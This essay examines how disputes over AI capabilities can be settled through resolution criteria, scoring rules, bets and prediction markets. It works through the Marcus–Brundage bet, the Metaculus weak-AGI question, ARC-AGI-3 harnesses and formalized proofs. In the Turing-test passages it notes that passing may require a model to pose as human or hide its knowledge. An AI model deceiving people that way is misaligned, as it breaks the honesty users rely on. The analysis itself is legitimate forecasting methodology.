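# Testing public disagreements about AI capabilities with recorded predictions

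## What makes a claim about AI testable

A recorded prediction is a statement about the future, written down before anyone knows the outcome so that other people can check it afterwards. Weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and gamblers each developed ways of doing this, and people who argue about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do now, and what they will be able to do by some later date, have borrowed from all of them. In any one dispute, the skeptic expects slower progress and the enthusiast expects faster progress. Both terms are neutral, and the same person can be a skeptic on one question and an enthusiast on another.

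*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes older predictions about AI as mostly informal, with vague targets and no tracking. It cites an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had already failed. Writing predictions down is part of the remedy, but it is harder to word them so that an outcome can count against them.

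### A prediction that both sides could win

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI, wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" (*Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025*, Inquirer technology site, 2024). He repeated the prediction in April in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as guessing "around the end of next year", while HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes "probably next year, within two years" from the same interview. So even the deadline could be the end of 2025 or the spring of 2026.

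Suppose the two sides meet after 2025 ends. The enthusiast can point to July 2025, when Musk presented xAI's chatbot Grok 4 and called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (Fortune, 2025). Musk was promoting his company's product, but the claim has some merit. Nobody can answer graduate-level questions in every subject, so a chatbot had arguably surpassed every human in breadth of knowledge. The skeptic can point to a test that Sarma and colleagues describe, which divides human intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57 percent on it, where 100 percent would mean matching a well-educated adult, and had a serious gap in long-term memory.

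Both observations can be accurate, because "smarter" doesn't specify which one is meant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the more demanding meaning in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an open letter to Musk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas.) He offered to bet $1 million that no AI superior to the smartest individual people would arrive by the end of 2025, and a second backer, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. When Musk had not answered days later, Marcus commented that he wouldn't take the bet either in Musk's place, because the claim, if he understood it correctly, was so strong.

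Jessica Taylor grades other people's forecasts in a yearly list. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked Musk's statement "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult", where "jagged" means very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. The same list includes Musk's 2025 version, which said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

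More test results would not necessarily have settled the matter. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, extends this complaint to dated forecasts in general, where the date may be the most precise part and the thing to be measured the least precise. Vagueness does not explain every disagreement, though. The RAND review also found that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Removing the vagueness is worthwhile because there is a real dispute underneath it.

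### Falsifiability, and the trouble with "probably"

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation is incompatible with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, an early contrast between Einstein and Freud helped lead him to this view. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed highly improbable under the physics of the day. Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted the theory, but they supported it. Popper could not imagine any human behaviour that would contradict Freud's theory. He also held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He thought Marxism had made real predictions, but that its defenders patched the theory after those predictions failed.

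Musk's post has a deadline, which matters because nobody can ever refute the claim that "an AI smarter than any human will exist some day". It could always happen later. But Musk doesn't say what observation would refute his prediction, so a defender can redefine "smarter" after the year ends.

Even with a good description, somebody has to accept that the observation took place. Popper compared this step to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach by agreement, under rules and on evidence. Everyone then treats the verdict as fact, although a court can still quash it.

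The word "probably" also makes the claim harder to test. If no such AI appeared, Musk could reply that he had only called it probable, and logically he would be right, since even a 90 percent chance leaves a 10 percent chance that the event won't happen. Popper accepted that no finite run of observations strictly contradicts a statement of probability. He proposed, as a practical rule, that scientists agree to neglect extreme improbabilities when they test a hypothesis.

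Something similar works on a forecaster's record. Say someone makes twenty forecasts at 90 percent and ten of the events fail to happen. If 90 percent was the right figure each time and the events were independent, ten or more failures would turn up about seven times in a million. It is reasonable at that point to stop believing the 90s. (Independence is a large assumption with AI, where one strong new model can decide a dozen questions at once.)

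### Why the number has to be a number

A recorded prediction needs a numerical probability, because people read different odds into the same words. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* gives the classic example. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, a group of senior US intelligence analysts, which warned in March 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

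Kent then asked his fellow Board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, though they had assumed that agreeing on the wording meant they agreed about Yugoslavia.

Kent proposed a table that gave each phrase a percentage range: "almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6; "probable" 75, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50, give or take 10; "probably not" 30, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7, give or take 5. On that scale, Musk's "probably" means between 63 and 87 percent, but Musk never agreed to use the scale. Many of Kent's colleagues, some of whom he nicknamed "the poets", didn't either, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey of analysts and policy staff, listed "serious possibility" among the phrases without consensus.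 The most common answer was 60 percent among analysts and 70 among policy staff, and only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer.

### Forecast, criterion, resolution, calibration

A forecast is a dated statement of how likely an event is or what value a quantity will take. It needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for which observable facts will make the prediction count as true or false, and by when. Writing one for a disputed ability takes particular skill. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a project for training AI systems to forecast, breaks the criterion into the exact event, the source of the measurement, and the date that settles the question. Musk's post gives a rough date but no exact event or source of measurement.

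Resolution is the ruling that a prediction came true, did not come true, or cannot be decided. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a thesis on automating such rulings, places resolution closer to fact-checking than to forecasting, because the task is to establish whether something has already happened.

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70 percent of the things they call 70 percent likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when they put it below 20 percent. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance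 of rain when they thought it very likely.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten can say "30 percent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore recommends making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated on particular outcomes, as they can be while staying calibrated.

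### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take an enthusiast at 90 percent and a skeptic at 20 percent. If the event happens, the enthusiast scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the skeptic (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it does not happen, they score 0.81 and 0.04. (Brier's own version adds the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", so his figures are double these.)

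The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is written here without its minus sign, so lower is again better.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
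| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ sharply at extreme probabilities. Raising a wrong forecast from 99 to 100 percent adds only about 0.02 to its Brier score but makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares the infinite penalty to a gambler betting everything on the wrong outcome and being unable to keep playing. Some public forecasts about AI are this extreme. For example, one entry in Taylor's list puts the chance of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026 at zero.

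Why square the gap, when one could simply take its size? Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely. With the plain gap as the penalty, stating 70 percent costs 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, and stating 100 percent costs only 0.30. It pays to exaggerate. With the squared gap, someone who believes p and states q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

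The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. In the example, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21, and the exaggerated forecast of 100 percent has an expected penalty of 0.30. The logarithmic score also has its best expected value when q equals p. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper when stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. Brier wanted the same property in a score for weather forecasters, who might otherwise try to game the score instead of predicting the weather.

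Forecasters lose the incentive to report their true estimates if only first place counts. MacKay describes leading his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament with a few games left and replacing his own estimates with more cautious ones to protect his lead. Someone in second place is tempted to overstate their confidence and hope for luck. A public disagreement about AI can easily become winner-takes-all too, with the attention going to whoever made the boldest prediction that came true.

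Scores are also directly comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. If it rains on 10 percent of days, a person who always forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain gets an average Brier score of 0.09 without knowing any meteorology. If it rains on half of days, a person who knows just as little and always forecasts 50 percent gets a worse score of 0.25. A skeptic can get a very good average by forecasting only that extraordinary events will not happen next month.

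### Odds as probabilities

Betting odds also imply a probability. Someone who stakes 3 to win 1 gains 1 with probability p and loses 3 with probability 1 − p. The expected gain and loss are equal when p = 3(1 − p), so the break-even probability is 0.75. In general, the break-even probability for staking a to win b is a/(a + b).

Two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), bet on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026, using written criteria based on company revenues. Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000 if it crashes, and Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if it doesn't. At these stakes, the break-even probability of a crash is 5/30, or 16.67 percent. If both are betting to make money, Remmelt thinks a crash is more likely than that and Marcus thinks it is less likely. The bet doesn't show how far either person's estimate is from that probability.

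If an enthusiast gives a claim a 90 percent chance of being true and a skeptic gives it 20 percent, both expect to profit from a bet with any break-even probability in between. At 75 percent, the enthusiast stakes 3 to win 1 and expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. The skeptic expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. At least one of them is wrong about the odds, but a single outcome will not prove which.

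### Five ways to put a prediction on record

People who want to test a disagreement about AI mostly use one of five instruments, which differ in what the person predicting has to give up or commit to:

- In a bet, two people agree on terms and each puts money on one side.
- In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays a fixed sum if the event happens, so anyone who thinks the price is wrong has to risk a stake to say so.
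- For a public record, a person publishes a dated prediction and leaves it where others can find and grade it, as Taylor does every year.
- In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for a common list of questions and accept a score at the end.
- In an expert survey, people with relevant knowledge answer a questionnaire, usually with nothing to lose if they turn out wrong.

With any of the five, a question about next year's test scores can have an answer in a year. But Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of AGI itself has yet resolved in a way that would let anyone check the forecasters' calibration, and that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones.

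## Turning a disputed ability into a question with a definite answer

All five instruments depend on someone restating the disputed ability as a claim that a stranger could judge. Most of the difficulty lies in conditions that seem minor.

### What a criterion has to fix

Besides describing the task, a resolution criterion for an AI ability has to fix seven things:

- Which systems count: any software at all, a single general-purpose system, or only products that the public can use.
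- How much human help the system may have, both in preparation and during the task.
- How much money or computing the attempt may use.
- How reliable the system has to be. Succeeding once in a hundred tries and succeeding every time are very different abilities.
- The deadline, and whether the ability, the test or the announcement has to come before it.
- What evidence counts, including who picks the test material and who checks the result.
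- Whether somebody has to show the ability, or whether it only has to be feasible.

Deciding which systems count is harder than it looks because a model is always tested inside a harness, the software that passes it information and controls what it can remember. The organization ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's 2026 model in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7 percent at its highest effort setting. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations. There the model scored 98.6 percent at the same setting, and the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

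"Will GPT-6 Astra score 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3?" has two correct answers, depending on the harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should need only the standard harness. An enthusiast could fairly reply that human players can remember what they were thinking.

Requiring a demonstration makes the ruling easier but delays it until someone runs the test. A trader on Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, sold out of a market on the arrival of AGI for this reason. As the trader read the rules, someone would have to stage a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from people. Someone would also have to enter a leading model that pretends to be human, which AI companies train their models not to do. The trader expected the market to resolve years after AI had gained the ability.

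If the ability only has to be feasible, the question can be settled without waiting for a demonstration, but somebody has to estimate the result of a test that nobody ran. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* compares AI with the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. If no demonstration or late negative result turned up, the market's creator planned to settle it at a personal probability that one engineer could get an existing AI to out-forecast them in four months. Traders would then be betting partly on the creator's opinion.

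Question writers can easily leave this choice unmade. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market about the leading mathematics contest for school students, disagreed about which standard applied. The dispute behind the market was about whether the "technical capability" would exist at the end of 2025. One trader argued that a new model could therefore attempt the latest contest's problems afterwards, provided it had not seen them.

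### Marcus's 2022 offer to Musk

Gary Marcus has been writing criteria for AGI since at least 2022, when Musk said he expected it by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, called the term "pretty vague" and offered to bet $100,000 on five concrete predictions instead. He adapted them from a text that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus. In 2029, Marcus predicted, AI would not be able to:

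- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert;
- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win the bet if AI managed at least three of the tasks. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that other experts had raised the pot to $500,000 within days, but that Musk had not answered.

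This was much better than "AGI by 2029", but it still had gaps. Marcus hadn't specified whether one system had to manage all three tasks or whether three specialized systems would do. In June 2024 he clarified that it had to be a single system. That is a sensible reading of "general", but if Musk had accepted in 2022, he could have complained that Marcus was changing the terms halfway through. The person who turned the proof prediction into a market on Manifold also couldn't tell whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year, and chose the end.

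### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus found a taker for a later version. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, and in this dispute he is the enthusiast. Four of the five tasks from 2022 return with small changes. The two men left out the kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on robotics. In shortened form, the tasks are:

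1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, meaning invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
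5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, on the same terms as in 2022.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with the same limit on involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again with the same limit.
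10. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks (7, 8 and 9) call for prize-level work, so he cannot win unless AI can do at least one of those three. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten raised this with Marcus, and a reader of the original post told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. Marcus would win even if AI could do everything on the list except write great books, write great films and make great discoveries, an outcome many people would call a victory for the enthusiasts.

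Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. To break even on average, Brundage needs a 20/22 chance of winning, or about 91 percent, while Marcus needs only about 9 percent. The two men added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Both also pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but to a charity he chooses. The loser gives up only the choice of charity, so the stakes are weaker evidence of confidence than they seem. Someone who liked both charities equally would risk only their reputation by betting.

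Forecasters at first expected Brundage to lose. In January 2025, 54 of them on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning. The same page shows a 96 percent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. These forecasts are compatible because the 2030 question has a later deadline and a much lower threshold. A forecaster could expect rapid progress and still expect Marcus to win the bet.

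The terms of the bet cover most of the seven points, some of them loosely:

| Point | What the terms settle | What they leave to the judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | Not ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is fine | How general the systems have to be |
| Human help | About ten person-weeks of effort per task; "little or no human involvement" for tasks 7 to 9 | Whether ten weeks of editing a novel is too much involvement |
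| Cost | About $1 million of computing per task | Whether the cost of failed attempts counts |
| Reliability | 20 papers out of 20 for the proof task | What "reliably" means for novels and code |
| Deadline | The end of 2027 | Whether to accept a test in 2028 of a system from 2027 |
| Evidence | Judges may consult anyone and take months | Which films, games and papers to use |
| Shown or feasible | Feasible is enough | How to establish feasibility when nobody has tried |

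Marcus and Brundage chose feasibility as the standard so that Brundage wouldn't lose a task just because no company had a commercial reason to attempt it. But this standard requires giving broad discretion to a panel of judges, whom both men must agree on.

The video-game task shows how much discretion the judge has. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal for less than $600, according to Notebookcheck, but the game froze whenever the model needed to think, and the raw footage ran to about 24 hours. Portal is also not new, since it came out in 2007. The ARC-AGI-3 games are unfamiliar to the model, but they are small turn-based puzzles. Neither result fits the wording of task 4 well. Still, both cost far less than $1 million, and a judge who only has to decide what is feasible might rule for Brundage based on the two results together.

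Marcus and Brundage later made the obituary task stricter and the proof task easier. Obituaries now have to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who later conceded his own bet about AI (Be Giant, *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*), raised concerns about the structure of the proof task and discussed them with Davis. Judges now test the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it has to get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or that the AI can trace back to such libraries by reading at most N additional pages. Marcus and Brundage listed N as "TBA".

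### Has AI passed the proof task?

Converting a proof so that a computer can check it is called formalization, and most of the recent work uses a language called Lean. Human authors skip steps that seem obvious and cite centuries of earlier results, but a Lean proof must include every step. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out, people had formalized only a tiny fraction of mathematics. One reason to soften the task was that, under the original wording, a single short paper citing a deep theorem could have required the AI to formalize a whole field.

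In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Its AI, Claude, took 11 days. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's main library, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's platform. On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days.

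Marcus had commented on the tasks in September, in a post called *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He hoped to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten and added, "No AI to date has succeeded on any, AFAIK". A participant in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes the remark. It is a hedged claim about what AI has demonstrated, whereas the bet depends on what is feasible, so Marcus could be right that no AI has passed a task and still lose the bet when the judges meet.

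The two 2026 proofs are far larger than anything in the amended test and go well beyond the existing libraries, so it is now hard to argue that an ordinary paper is too difficult for AI. They are weaker evidence that AI would succeed reliably across 20 papers, because a company chooses which theorem to attempt and announces the attempts that work.

A perfect score is a severe requirement. If a system converts each paper correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 20 right is p²⁰. That chance is 12 percent when p is 90 percent, 36 percent when p is 95 percent, and 82 percent when p is 99 percent. The creator of the Manifold market on the same prediction set a much lower bar, requiring an AI that can handle at least 75 percent of the mathematics proofs that appear on a large preprint site in 2029. A system that barely met that standard would have about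 one chance in 300 of passing Marcus and Brundage's test.

On the other hand, a system with a success rate of 86 percent would get all 20 right about 5 percent of the time. The terms don't limit the number of attempts, though the judges would probably want to.

Forecasters already expect AI to do some version of the task. The Manifold market stood at 83 percent in May 2026. In August, 140 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 95.8 percent. Some of the gap may come from the different crowds and dates, so it doesn't measure how much the pass mark matters.

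Besides 20 papers that the developer did not pick, and a value for N, a judge would need several things:

- An account of the human work. Anthropic's case looks strong here. According to the technical report from Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Axiom Math's staff directed its agents, and three people working full-time for 24 days would use up the ten person-weeks.
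- The cost of each attempt, to compare with the $1 million.
- Somebody to read the formal statements. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. An ordinary research paper may need pages of definitions before anyone can even state its result, and an error there could make the theorem trivial.
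- A rule about libraries. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI be able to convert recent mathematical results*, a narrower market, lets the AI use human-written libraries for well-known results, but not for anything that the paper's authors thought new enough to prove. Without such a rule, the AI might simply look up the answer.
- A sound version of Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug that let a very short bogus proof of the theorem pass as correct in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The flaw was in Lean, not in Claude's proof, and a newer version fixes it. But a judge would have to check the checker.

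Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems is closer to a test of breadth. Axiom Math's system had solved 264 of the problems by September 2026. But the theorems are already stated in Lean, so the leaderboard doesn't test translation from ordinary mathematical language, which is a large part of the task in the bet.

The proof task has an unusually clear pass mark. People who graded the other tasks at the end of 2025 had less clear criteria. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Marcus, the skeptic, wrote that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any". His estimate therefore ran from zero to four, a wide range for a bet that requires eight.

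### Strict questions that miss the point

It is easy to decide whether an AI has met a strict criterion, but the criterion may not measure the ability that people care about. Loosening the criterion to capture that ability can make it impossible to decide whether the AI has met it.

Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI, one of the site's most popular, takes the strict approach. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

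- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- answer Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
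- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game, so that people can't bundle four separate programs together.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done, all but the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) lists the models he credited: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. But the question requires a single system to do all four tasks. A newer model could presumably do the three he counted, but someone would still have to test it.

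The Turing test component has proved hard to resolve. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, ended as "Ambiguous". Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to new forecasts by December 2024 but had not yet been resolved. The component was also a doubtful measure of intelligence from the start, because a system may have to hide what it knows to pass. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* gives the example of asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer would be useful but would give the machine away, while "no idea" would sound human.

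The limit on SAT exams dates from a time when researchers trained a system for a particular test. Developers now train models on huge collections of text from the web, which very likely include more than ten SAT exams. Read literally, the limit could exclude most leading models for a reason that has little to do with their ability. Mollick counted the component as done anyway. AI companies have little to gain from having a model explore the 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

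At one point the Metaculus community expected the first weakly general AI system on 18 October 2025. By the end of October 2025, some 1,700 people had made forecasts, and the estimate was 17 October 2027. The two-year shift could mean that AI had progressed more slowly than forecasters expected, but it could equally mean that they had reread the question's criteria.

A developer could also satisfy the criterion by training an existing model further on these four tasks, without making it any more general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* covers the same worry about Metaculus's stricter question on a "general" AI system. Its seven traders put a 76 percent chance on the criteria being met by a system that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling AGI. Seven people's play-money bets aren't much evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

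A looser version of the weak question, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, did no better. It would resolve yes if weak AGI had been achieved and "industry experts" agreed. One person wanted to bet but refused those terms because they thought industry experts were biased. Another bet no because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements, which come from Metaculus and which an industry expert might well ignore. This made it hard to know what the market's 29 percent probability referred to.

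### Benchmarks that fill up or change

A benchmark score is a more convenient proxy than a chatbot contest, because anyone with access to the test can repeat the measurement. But AI systems now quickly reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. At that point the benchmark can't measure further progress, and skeptics and enthusiasts no longer disagree about next year's score.

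The usual remedy is a harder benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in its series, and ARC Prize intends to keep revising the series as AI advances. These revisions make sense for research but make forecasts ambiguous. If somebody predicts that "AI will still fail ARC-AGI in 2028", a skeptic can say the prediction came true because AI fails the newest version, while an enthusiast can say it was wrong because AI has beaten earlier ones. The prediction needs to specify the version and, given Astra's two scores, the harness as well.

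A narrow benchmark can still settle a narrow disagreement. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would need many more actions than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when they eventually solved it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions they took on each level. In the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong for the leading models.

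The same result did not help settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games are small and follow fixed rules. Marcus called the score "great and impressive" but said it did not prove AGI. He expected Astra to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure.

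## Who decides the outcome, and what happens when the terms are unclear

No criterion covers every case, so someone has to rule on the cases it misses. Marcus and Brundage left this to judges they must both accept. Other people have relied on a published statistic, one of the parties, the website that hosts the question, or a group of experts who will vote years later. These arrangements tend to fail in different ways.

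### Five kinds of judge

A named data source can settle a prediction without anyone having to exercise judgment, but its publisher may revise the data, change the method or stop publishing. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from 339 experts and from other groups. Panelists forecast the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. They saw a starting figure of 2 percent, from an early version of a study. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a newer version of the study puts the figure between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, and uses the midpoint of 4.1. The median expert's forecast of 18 percent is therefore a ninefold rise from the early figure or roughly a fourfold rise from the newer midpoint.

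The institute's criterion, as reproduced in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, takes the answer from a future edition of the study or from a similar study that an appointed panel selects, so people will have to choose a replacement if the data source fails.

A panel that both sides agree on can decide questions that no statistic covers, such as whether a novel is any good. But the two sides may never agree on whom to appoint, or the judges may lose interest before a bet lasting several years ends.

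Letting one of the parties decide the outcome is quick and easy. It can work, as when Daniel Litt conceded his own bet, but people tend to judge evidence for their own side generously. The same problem can arise on Manifold, where the person who writes a question usually also resolves it.

A platform has procedures and, ideally, no stake in the answer. Its rulings tend to follow the letter of the question, so a lot of money can depend on one word. In June 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket were disputing a $345 million question about peace with Iran, because there was an interim agreement but the contract required a "permanent" one, as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. Large holders have more votes, and they may have money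 on the question themselves. A bet about AI could raise the same problem, since "reliably" in Marcus and Brundage's terms is at least as vague as "permanent".

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Four years earlier, he had caused a similar dispute by ruling on his own bet.

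### Alexander's image bet

In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, was bad at compositionality, or combining the parts of a description correctly. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them, it drew most of the pieces but muddled their colours and positions. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. One of his commenters, Vitor, thought a fix would require a real understanding of the world, and offered to bet.

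They agreed to give five prompts to the best image generator available on 1 June 2025:

- a stained glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick;
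- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

The generator would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. (The data-labelling company Surge AI, which became involved later, gives the stake as $3,000.)

These terms are good by the standards of most AI bets because they fix the number of tries, the date, the pass mark and the judge. Three months later, however, Alexander (2022) announced the result in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Someone at Google had run the prompts through Imagen, the company's model, and Alexander counted three successes: the cat, the llama and the basketball.

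Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He described the last picture as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", recognizable by a little hat, and let it pass because the original bet hadn't asked for a robot. He was stricter about the number of images. Another Google model, Parti, succeeded on two prompts, but he didn't count a third that it got right in its eleventh image.

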